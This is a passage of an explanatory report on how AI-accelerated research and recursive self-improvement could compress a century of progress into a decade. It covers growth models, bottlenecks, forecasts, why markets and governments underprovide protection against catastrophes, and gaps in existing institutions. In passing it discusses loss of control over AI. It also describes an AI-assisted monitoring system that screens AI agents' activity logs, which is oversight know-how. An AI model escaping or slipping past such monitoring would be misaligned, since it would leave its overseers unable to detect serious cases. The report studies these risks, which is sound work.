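MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who could do the same work. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Companies could therefore run about 25 times as many copies each year as the year before, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%. MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human research effort, based on comparing a 2,400% increase with a 4% one. At these rates, AI research effort would double about 80 times as often.

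Such rapid growth could make the change sudden. If AI did 1% as much research as people do, and that amount grew 25-fold each year, AI would do 25% as much as people after one year and 6.25 times as much after two.

To work out how much effort a compressed century needs, they use a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. In the model, λ is 0.75 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β is 2.4 because ideas get harder to find. In the long run, technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort, so 4% growth in effort gives 1.25% growth in technology. For technology to progress ten times as fast, effort must immediately jump 21.5-fold and then grow 40% a year. After ten years, effort is 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620 times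 its original level.

Even the cautious scenario far exceeds this. Once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold each year, so after a decade it is about ten million times larger. The formula then gives the equivalent of more than 300 years of progress at the current rate.

The formula counts only thinking, but research also needs equipment, materials and time for experiments. If thinking makes up 70% of the input and nothing else grows, the required increase rises from about 620-fold to about 7,400-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for 10,000-fold, which is still far less than ten-million-fold. However, this adjustment assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. They also mention a model in which each additional researcher adds less than the one before, because some experiments have to follow one another. In this model, a ten-million-fold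 increase in effort speeds up progress only about 13-fold. They accept that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear, especially if ideas also get harder to find.

Slow steps limit the pace of discovery, however fast the other steps become. If waiting for experiments takes up 20% of the time a discovery needs, and AI makes everything else instant, discoveries come only five times as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires the waiting to take up no more than 10%. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They add that average progress could be very fast even if drug development and particle physics lagged behind mathematics and computer science. For hazards, the average matters less than which fields speed up. For example, faster mathematics would do little to bring mirror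 bacteria closer if laboratory work were the obstacle.

### What a compressed century might contain

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how it is handled would significantly affect the value of present and future life. Their list includes loss of control over AI, concentration of power, the treatment of digital beings that might be conscious, and the ownership of resources in space.

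New weapons could include drones the size of a large beetle. One for every person on Earth would fit in one large aircraft hangar, so a government or group could perhaps build them in secret. Atomically precise manufacturing, which would assemble objects by guiding individual molecules, could produce medicines and computer chips but also mirror bacteria. Much larger industries could also build much larger nuclear arsenals, which would make a severe nuclear winter more likely.

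Peaceful growth could be dangerous on the same scale, because small harms can add up here too. If fusion reactors produced half as much power as the sunlight that reaches Earth, their waste heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees, even if nobody burned any fossil fuel.

They expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years during such a period. They do not conclude that rapid progress would be worse overall, since it would also bring better defences and make people rich enough to spend more on safety, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. They call their list incomplete and think that technologies nobody has imagined "might be most of them". Both this and Karnofsky's similar remark in 2013 are plausible judgements, not estimates.

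### The feedback loop in AI research

AI research effort might grow even faster than these trends suggest, because AI can help to improve AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. But a feedback loop can also fade. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959, which saved time for researchers, including photocopier designers. Photocopiers did not improve explosively, because each one made the designers of the next only slightly more productive.

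Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the loop has to be. In their model, A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. C is the capability of AI, and Ȧ is the speed at which A improves. An elasticity, ε, is the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% change in another causes. Progress keeps accelerating, even with no growth in human staff or computing power, if:

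ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

The first term covers the direct effect of past progress on further progress. In traditional industries it is well below 1, because researchers find the easy ideas first. The second term covers the feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and that AI then finds still better algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. They calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since companies introduced coding agents, or roughly 60% of the necessary strength. If the loop stayed at 60%, a 10% improvement would lead to a further 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, for a total of about 25%.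 At 100% or more, each gain would be at least as large as the one before it.

The loop appears to be getting stronger, but the estimate is rough. Two of its co-authors call the estimate "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. One of the main uncertainties is how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates for the whole training process, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. The second is nearly twice the first on the model's logarithmic scale, so switching from the lower to the higher figure would nearly double the estimated strength of the loop, with everything else equal.

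The length of each round also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capabilities can approach infinity at a fixed date only if this length rapidly approaches zero. Suppose each round doubles AI's capability. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If every round takes at least a month, growth can still be very fast, but capability never becomes infinite.

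### What could slow the loop

Computing power for experiments is one possible bottleneck. A company with a million AI researchers might still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to examine how far research labour can replace computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

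AI may also help with only part of the work. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts the amount one of them needs by a factor of 100. The total falls to 50.5% of the original, so overall efficiency only roughly doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress surges until the part that AI cannot improve holds it back.

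The distinction between narrow and broad capabilities matters more for other fields. AI might become excellent at improving AI software, where computers can check results quickly, without becoming equally good at biology or engineering. The dangers of AI could then grow very quickly without a similar increase in hazards from the rest of science.

Physical production sets limits too. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the computing power used for the largest training runs could grow about 10,000-fold before electricity and other constraints stopped it. Further growth would depend on how fast the world could build power stations and chip factories, which they think robots could eventually do. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years and three-quarters of them were doing so at any time, the number of factories would double about every two and a half years. The Decoder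 reports that Anthropic considers a stall caused by shortages of energy or chips unlikely because it sees no flattening of progress so far. But a future shortage would not necessarily slow progress now.

Regulation also causes delays. American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. Governments could shorten such delays, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect competition between countries to push them to do so. Any delays that remain could slow protective technologies more than dangerous ones, because a vaccine maker has to complete trials and wait for approval, while somebody making a pathogen as a weapon does not.

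### How much research AI does now

Most of the direct evidence comes from AI companies' reports about themselves. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. The share of the work that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is one level below full autonomy, which Claude has not reached in any area that Anthropic measured. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work.

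Anthropic compiled these figures from its own internal messages and documents. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which could make such claims easier to check.

Claude's share of the work does not measure how much faster the work gets done. *RSI Is the New AGI* also cites Anthropic's own figures that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5%, and that each employee produces about eight times as much code as before. But human review of the code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic has also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it can attribute to AI.

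Evidence from outside the AI companies supports the same conclusion. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Finished software also requires testing, design and decisions about what to build, which can all delay a release.

Standard tests of AI do not establish whether it makes discovery faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. The success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. But reproducing a result is easier than discovering one, and Anthropic acknowledges that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development.

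### Forecasts of growth

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy range from almost nothing to growth without limit. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Daron Acemoglu, 2024) estimates that AI will raise productivity by 0.66% over ten years. This figure is the share of economic tasks that AI will profitably affect in that time, 4.6%, multiplied by an average cost saving of 14.4%. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple simulation in which growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

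| Forecast | What AI does | Productivity or output |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Makes 4.6% of tasks cheaper | 0.66% higher after ten years |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Brings a century of progress in a decade | Productivity grows by about 13% a year |
| Growiec and Prettner | Replaces all human labour | Output growth could approach 20–30% a year |
| Davidson and colleagues | Does all software research and 5% of other work | Infinite growth within six years |

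These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of AI. Acemoglu estimates AI's near-term effects on existing tasks, while the others calculate what would follow if AI could do research or replace human workers. As Growiec and Prettner explain, models of gradual task automation suggest limited growth, but the reasoning changes if AI also produces new ideas or can do all human cognitive work. The number of computers can keep growing much faster than the human population.

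Forecasters also disagree about how much the tasks that stay slow would limit growth. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold for explosive growth at only 13% of tasks automated. Its formula assumes that abundant output from automated tasks can make up for scarce output from the rest. The economists Jones and Tonetti argue that without this assumption, each additional AI worker adds less than the one before, and growth trails off. Davidson and colleagues answer that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The dispute is therefore partly about how quickly AI will take over the remaining human tasks, which current evidence from software companies cannot show.

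Infinite growth is physically impossible, so the six-year figure cannot be a literal forecast. Models of explosive growth can still be informative about the years before growth reaches physical limits. For new hazards, what matters most is whether research speeds up. An economy could also grow quickly by producing more of what it already makes, which would enlarge known hazards, such as carbon emissions, without necessarily creating new ones.

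### Whether recognition would speed up too

In the earlier illustration, a new hazard arises every ten years and people take 20 years to recognise it, so an average of two hazards are unrecognised at any time. If hazards arose ten times as often and the lag stayed the same, that average would rise to 20 after 20 years. After a single compressed decade there would be 11 unrecognised hazards, ten from that decade and one from the decade before.

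A tenfold increase in scientific progress might not increase hazards by the same factor. CFCs became dangerous only because companies produced them in huge quantities for decades, and faster research does not automatically speed up production. Research could also speed up mostly in fields that create few hazards.

AI might also shorten the 20-year lag in recognising hazards. If 15 of those years are research that AI could speed up tenfold, and the other five cannot be shortened, the lag would fall to 6.5 years. With one new hazard a year, an average of 6.5 hazards would then be unrecognised at any time. If the whole lag were research time, it would fall to two years, and the average would fall to two hazards.

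Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs by connecting facts from several fields, without waiting for visible damage. Their case suggests that research time can make up much of the lag. AI might be good at making such connections. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI researchers to be experts in many subjects at once, and so better at applying ideas from one field to another. They also hope that AI will eventually forecast better than the best human forecasters, though its long-range forecasts would be just as hard to check.

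Somebody also has to check the warnings, and there could be many. For example, Mint reports that one of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents flags about 100,000 records of their activity each week, of which about 50 reach a person. AI does the rest of the sorting, so it has to be reliable enough to recognise the serious cases. A search for new hazards in all of science could face the same difficulty, and nobody would know in advance what a serious case looks like. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that people may become so wary of AI's powers of persuasion that they reject accurate warnings.

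MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some dangers of rapid progress may arrive before the highly capable AI that some people expect to solve them, one that shares human goals. They add that such an AI could not greatly speed up everything that has to follow a warning, such as negotiating a treaty. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol 13 years after the first warning about CFCs. If research moved ten times as fast, 130 years of progress at today's rate would happen in that time.

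## Why markets and governments supply too little protection

In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute gave four reasons why markets and governments tend to spend too little on protection from global catastrophes: protection benefits every country whether or not it pays, the dangers have no precedent, the costs of regulation fall on a few while its benefits are spread among many, and future generations have no vote. Three other problems add to these: companies cannot pay for harm that exceeds their assets, competitors fear falling behind, and a single reckless or mistaken actor can put everyone at risk.

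### Protection as a global public good

A global public good benefits every country, whether or not that country helps pay for it. Suppose 20 equal countries can each set up a disease-detection network that costs 10 and brings benefits worth 100 worldwide, or 5 per country. Each country would pay 10 for its own network and receive only 5 from it, so none sets one up. If all 20 did, each would pay 10 and receive 100, but any one of them could still gain by dropping out, because it would save 10 and lose only 5.

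Companies have a similar problem when they cannot charge for most of the good they do. In 2021 a group of economists estimated in *Science* that the capacity to make 3 billion courses of Covid-19 vaccine a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or about $5,800 per course. Manufacturers charged between $6 and $40 per course, so they had much less incentive to build extra factories quickly than the benefits justified.

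The problem is smaller for large countries. In the example above, a country that received more than 10 of the 100 would pay for a network by itself. The United States, which produces about a quarter of the world's output, has funded most of the search for dangerous asteroids, although every country benefits. But one country's money is not always enough. The Institute notes that for some threats a single country that refuses to cooperate could cause severe problems.

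### How much protection would be worth

The Institute's estimate that protection is worth at least $200 billion a year starts from world output of $70 trillion a year. With no growth and a discount rate of 3%, all future output is worth 70/0.03, or $2,333 trillion, which the brief rounds down to $2,000 trillion. It spreads a 10% risk of catastrophe evenly over a century, which gives 0.1% a year, and assumes that a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of the total value:

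0.001 × 0.1 × $2,000 trillion = $200 billion a year

The arithmetic is correct. The table shows how the answer changes with one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Risk of 1% per century instead of 10% | $20 billion |
| Catastrophe destroys everything instead of a tenth | $2 trillion |
| Discount rate of 1% instead of 3% | About $700 billion |
| Discount rate of 5% instead of 3% | About $140 billion |
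| Protection removes a tenth of the risk instead of all of it | $20 billion |

A tenfold error in the probability or in the share destroyed changes the answer tenfold. The probability matters most because it is the least certain input. The 10% comes from the informal Oxford survey of 2008. The calculation also assumes that protection removes the whole risk, which no known measure could do. If every other figure were right, a programme that removed 1% of the risk would be worth only $2 billion a year.

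The estimate also shows why national self-interest is not enough. If losses are proportional to output, a country with 3% of world output would receive about $6 billion of the $200 billion benefit. It would have reason to spend something on prevention, but far less than the measure is worth to the world.

### No precedent to attract attention

Governments usually prepare for a danger after it has hurt somebody. In 2015 a traveller brought MERS to South Korea, where it infected 186 people and killed 38. The government then changed the law so it could approve medical tests quickly in an emergency, and in early 2020 it approved a Covid-19 test within weeks. Similarly, concern about AI safety grew after the breach of Hugging Face, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

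Countries that pay for a global public good must first agree on how large the danger is. The Future of Humanity Institute contrasts this with ordinary markets, where a few speculators who foresee a danger can change the price of that risk before anything happens. Davies (2024), who works for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank that favours free markets, nevertheless argues in *Apocalypse Next* that markets do not price risk correctly and that policymakers rely on mistaken statistical assumptions. Investors also have little reason to bet on the end of civilisation, because they could not collect their winnings.

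A small or distant event can sometimes take the place of a precedent. In 1994, fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left marks as large as the Earth. Four years later, NASA set a goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. The scientists who opposed mirror bacteria acted without any such event, but they had few commercial interests to overcome.

### Concentrated costs and dispersed benefits

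Suppose a safety rule would cost ten companies $100 million each and give 300 million people safety benefits worth $10 each. The benefits are $3 billion and the costs $1 billion, so the rule is worthwhile. But each company has reason to spend millions of dollars opposing it, while few people would give up an afternoon to defend a benefit of $10. If the rule does prevent a disaster, nobody can show that the disaster would otherwise have happened.

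When the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to limit CFC production in 1980, makers and users of CFCs formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to argue against new rules. The agency did not adopt the limits. The people who would have developed skin cancer decades later could not organize to support the limits, because they did not know they would be the ones affected.

Companies can also try to shift responsibility. The World Economic Forum's *Complex risks in the changing world* (2024) predicts that AI companies will blame other parts of their industry, much as large emitters of greenhouse gases emphasise individuals' lifestyles. It concludes that self-regulation will not be enough, but legislation is slow. By its figures, the size of the largest known AI training run grew about 260-fold between April 2021, when the European Commission proposed its AI Act, and early 2024.

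Some lobbying does favour regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws that would require AI companies, including Anthropic, which Amodei runs, to assess risks, accept outside testing and limit the use of AI to build its successors. A company may support regulation because it believes in it, because it wants its rivals to bear the same costs, or because smaller rivals would find compliance harder. The World Economic Forum warns against rules that put a disproportionate burden on start-ups. The people regulation would protect sometimes organise too. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

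### Future generations have no vote

Many of the people who would benefit from preventing a catastrophe are children or not yet born, so politicians who face an election within a few years gain little by serving them. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after natural disasters but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of future damage.

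Many of those voters would have benefited from the preparation themselves, so a lack of votes cannot be the whole explanation. The lack of votes also has little to do with the $200 billion estimate, because at a discount rate of 3%, output more than a century away makes up only about 5% of the $2,333 trillion. Later generations matter far more to someone who counts all lives equally. The Future of Humanity Institute quotes Carl Sagan's calculation that extinction would prevent about 500 trillion people from being born, assuming a population of about 5 billion would otherwise have lasted 10 million years, with each person living 100 years.

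### The limits of liability and insurance

Companies that must pay for the harm they cause have a reason to prevent it, but they cannot pay more than they own. Suppose a company with assets of $1 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the expected cost to the company is only $1 million, so spending more than $1 million a year on prevention would reduce its expected profits. Even Anthropic, which Scripps News valued at around $1.3 trillion in November 2026, is worth less than 1% of the $200 trillion loss in the Institute's estimate. A company that caused human extinction would pay nothing, because there would be no courts or claimants left.

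The Institute proposes that research institutes in dangerous fields should have to buy insurance against catastrophic accidents. Insurers would charge less for safer work, giving researchers a reason to choose it. This could work for an accident that an insurer can afford. Insurers stay solvent by covering many customers who are unlikely to suffer losses at the same time, but a global catastrophe would affect nearly all of them together. Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, told its members in 2022 to exclude the most severe state-backed cyberattacks from their standard cyber policies. American law limits the nuclear industry's liability for a reactor accident to about $16 billion.

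The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested a partial solution for AI. When a company causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts could add damages for the larger harm it risked. The company would then pay while it still could, but this helps only if small accidents come before large ones.

### Competitors who fear falling behind

In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause the development of more capable AI if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It withdrew this pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

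Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for the change. Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company alone could not achieve the strongest security the policy might require, because protection against the most capable states would probably need government help. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that the company also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since this could trigger a costly pause.

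The change was smaller than it looked, because an earlier version of the policy already allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protection. In the 2026 version, Anthropic kept the existing safeguards and said it would still delay if it had a clear lead, or if all its closest rivals had strong safety measures and it did not. Williams and Freund thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep, but they still worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies would weaken their commitments.

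Many people in the industry describe the same pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition acknowledging that no company could realistically slow down alone. AI companies may prefer not to slow down whatever their rivals do, just as each country in the earlier example would rather drop out whatever the others did.

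In November 2026, Anthropic on its own delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security, and its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay shows that competition leaves some room for caution. The share price rise is weaker evidence that investors reward caution, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and had already fluctuated widely.

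Anthropic's waiting periods help show how much competition matters. Nolan reports that Amodei wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic itself will try waiting 14 days.

Amodei argues that companies can also compete to be safer. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he claims those companies then become more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies similar to Anthropic's within months of Anthropic publishing its first version. But publishing a policy requires a company to give up much less than pausing does, so this does not show that rivals would copy a pause.

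Companies could instead agree to slow down together, but an agreement between competitors to hold back their products might break competition law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that this legal risk may discourage even clearly beneficial cooperation. A writer for Lawfare considers a coordinated pause the clearest example of the problem.

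### The unilateralist's curse

Some actions affect the whole world even if only one actor takes them. Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, warn that geoengineering could let a single country alter the global climate. According to a case study in their chapter, even a wealthy individual might be able to do so, and suddenly stopping geoengineering could cause catastrophic warming. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking the government. The amount was far too small to affect the climate, but Mexico responded by announcing a ban on such experiments.

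An actor does not need to be malicious to do harm. Suppose a geoengineering project would do more harm than good, and each of 20 governments has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic government decides for everyone, and it is the most likely to have overestimated the benefits. Governments that rely on the same scientific advice would tend to make the same mistakes, which would lower the chance below 64%.

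Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that anyone able to act alone should take into account that others have chosen not to. Giving every government a veto would create the opposite problem. If a project were beneficial and each of the 20 governments had a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there would again be a 64% chance that at least one would block it.

### Why the Montreal Protocol succeeded

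Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer, a global public good, even though the CFC industry had opposed regulation, mainly because the Montreal Protocol was a bargain for large countries. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites an official American estimate that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, its benefits would still have been $1,373 billion. The estimate places a high value on lives saved far in the future, but acting alone would have been worthwhile even if the benefits were overstated fiftyfold.

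Other conditions helped. The ozone hole had worried the public. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, could expect to sell substitutes, and it supported international limits from 1986. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and its rich members later paid the extra costs of poorer ones, so countries had less to gain by refusing to take part.

The United States had a much weaker incentive to join the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change than the Montreal Protocol. Sunstein cites an estimate that Kyoto would have cost the country $325 billion and brought it only $12 billion in benefits. The United States never ratified it. The two cases suggest that a country's own share of the benefits matters more than the size of the global benefit. A slowdown in AI would be harder to agree on than the Montreal Protocol, because companies have no safer substitute to sell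 and experts disagree about the danger.

### The case that governments over-regulate

The opposing view is that governments restrict new technology too much. Officials may lose their jobs for approving a dangerous product but are rarely blamed for blocking a useful one, because the people it would have helped do not know what they missed. The benefits of innovation can therefore be as widely spread and hard to see as the benefits of safety.

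After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close all its nuclear power stations and replaced much of their output with coal power. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that this cost about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution. Even the highest estimates they found for the benefits, such as a lower risk of accidents, were far smaller.

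The long historical record is also evidence in favour of new technology. Beckstead and Ord note that average income in Britain rose more than sevenfold over 150 years, while life expectancy doubled from about 40 to 80. These figures already include the harm that technology did. But careful regulation may have contributed to these gains, and a record without a global catastrophe is little guide to preventing one.

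Some critics argue that attention to global catastrophes diverts money and effort from more urgent problems. Davies replies that they underestimate the probability of a catastrophe, but he accepts that doing nothing about a real risk can be reasonable if prevention costs too much. Governments do not apply that test consistently. In 1995 Tammy Tengs and colleagues compared the costs of 500 ways to save lives in the United States. The median cost of saving a year of life was $19,000 for medical measures and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances. With differences that large, a government could easily spend too much on some familiar dangers and too little on catastrophic ones.

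## What existing institutions cover and what they leave out

Most institutions that deal with catastrophic risks cover only one kind of danger. The table lists the main ones, with approximate staff and budget figures for 2025 or 2026.

| Hazard | Main treaty or body | Mandate | Power to inspect | Staff or budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Stop the spread of nuclear weapons | Regular inspections in member countries without nuclear weapons, few in nuclear-armed ones | 2,500 staff, over €400 million a year |
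| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Ban biological weapons | None | Four staff, $2 million a year |
| Climate change | UN climate convention (1992), Paris Agreement (2015) | Limit warming | None, but experts review national reports | Core budget of €40 million a year |
| Pandemics | World Health Organization (WHO), International Health Regulations (2005) | Detect and contain outbreaks | None without the country's consent | $2.1 billion a year for all WHO's work |
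| AI, worldwide | UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2025) | Assess the evidence | None | 40 part-time experts |
| AI, European Union | AI Office, under the AI Act (2024) | Enforce rules on general-purpose models | Can demand documents and test models | More than 125 staff |
| Hazards not yet identified | None | None | None | None |

The IAEA's budget is more than 200 times that of the Biological Weapons Convention. About a third of it pays for inspections, and that third alone is dozens of times the Convention's whole budget. Nobody set these budgets by comparing the two dangers, and respondents to the 2008 Oxford survey thought an engineered pandemic more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. The budgets differ partly because enriched uranium is scarce and fairly easy to detect, whereas a laboratory that could make a biological weapon may look much like one that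 makes vaccines.

Large budgets don't guarantee control either. The IAEA cannot limit the arsenals of nuclear-armed states. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. When Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in November, they agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The United States also left the Paris Agreement and the WHO in January 2026.

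### Where the mandates stop

Some mandates cover unforeseen threats within their own field. The Biological Weapons Convention applies to weapons based on any organism or toxin, including weapons not yet invented. By the 1990s the International Health Regulations applied only to cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty under them to report SARS, a new lung disease, when it appeared in 2002. In 2005 governments replaced the list of diseases with a duty to report any event that might become an international health emergency, whatever its cause.

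Hazards that fall between fields, such as mirror bacteria, are harder to assign to an existing institution. A government that built mirror bacteria as a weapon would break the Biological Weapons Convention, and countries would have to report an outbreak to the WHO. But neither rule stops a laboratory from creating them for research, which some scientists aimed to do until recently. The WHO and the UN Scientific Advisory Board have both examined the danger, but they can only give advice.

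Even a successful treaty can leave out part of the problem it addresses. The Montreal Protocol controls listed chemicals, and adding a new one takes an amendment that countries must ratify. The Protocol still does not control nitrous oxide, which comes largely from farming, although A. R. Ravishankara and colleagues found in 2009 that it had become the most important ozone-depleting gas that people emit.

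### The UK National Risk Register

Some governments keep a single list of all the emergencies they might face. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* is the public version of a more detailed internal assessment. The register covers 95 risks, up from 89 in 2025, according to the Business Continuity Institute's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters*.

UK government officials score each risk in the National Risk Register from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that they judge likelihood over two years for deliberate attacks and over five years for everything else. They plan for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely extremes.

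These choices suit emergency planners but make rare global catastrophes look unimportant. Ord's estimate for unforeseen anthropogenic risks, 1 in 30 per century, is about 0.17% over five years, which would fall in the register's lowest likelihood band (below 0.2%). A high impact score cannot offset this low likelihood because the top of the impact scale is set too low. In the 2023 edition, any event causing more than 1,000 deaths got the top score for fatalities, so a severe industrial accident could score the same as the end of civilisation. In the 2026 edition, a failure of the drinking water supply and a pandemic have identical scores.

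The register includes one unidentified danger, "Disease X", which is the WHO's name for a future pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. The government puts its likelihood at 5–25% and assumes that up to half the population would fall ill. Officials can make this estimate because a new pathogen would probably behave somewhat like earlier ones. They have no similar history for an unknown technology, and the register has no entry for one. However, the government also prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services.

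AI counts as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure that gradually erodes security or prosperity. The government assesses 26 such risks separately in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include loss of control over AI. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis replied that officials keep all risks under review. Another minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), acknowledged that many experts take the possibility of losing control seriously. The new register, published on 14 July, still treated AI as a chronic risk. Two days later Hugging Face disclosed its breach. The main attack had lasted about three days, which is closer to the register's definition of an acute emergency.

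New entries in the register tend to follow similar events. The 2026 edition added "digital resilience failure" because of the CrowdStrike outage two years earlier, and added a cyberattack on water systems after reported attacks on that sector. This is a sensible way to learn about dangers that first appear on a small scale.

### The American act of 2022

According to RAND, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The Act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, according to The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), so it avoids the dispute about what besides extinction might destroy humanity's prospects.

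The Act's examples of threats end with an open category, dangers from the use and development of "emerging technologies". RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers only six named risks. It estimates their likelihood and consequences where it can, and considers whether each risk will change in the next decade. AI is the only emerging technology with its own summary, and there is no summary for unrecognised dangers.

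The timetable is also slow. Congress asked for the assessment within a year, but it appeared in October 2024, about ten months late. The Act requires a new one only every ten years, which might be often enough for supervolcanoes but is too slow for AI, whose abilities in late 2026 are far beyond those RAND could have examined.

The Act also requires federal agencies to plan how they would keep people alive after a catastrophe, but it gives no agency the power to restrict a dangerous technology. Officials could study a new hazard that appeared between assessments, but the Act would not require them to.

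### The Sendai Framework

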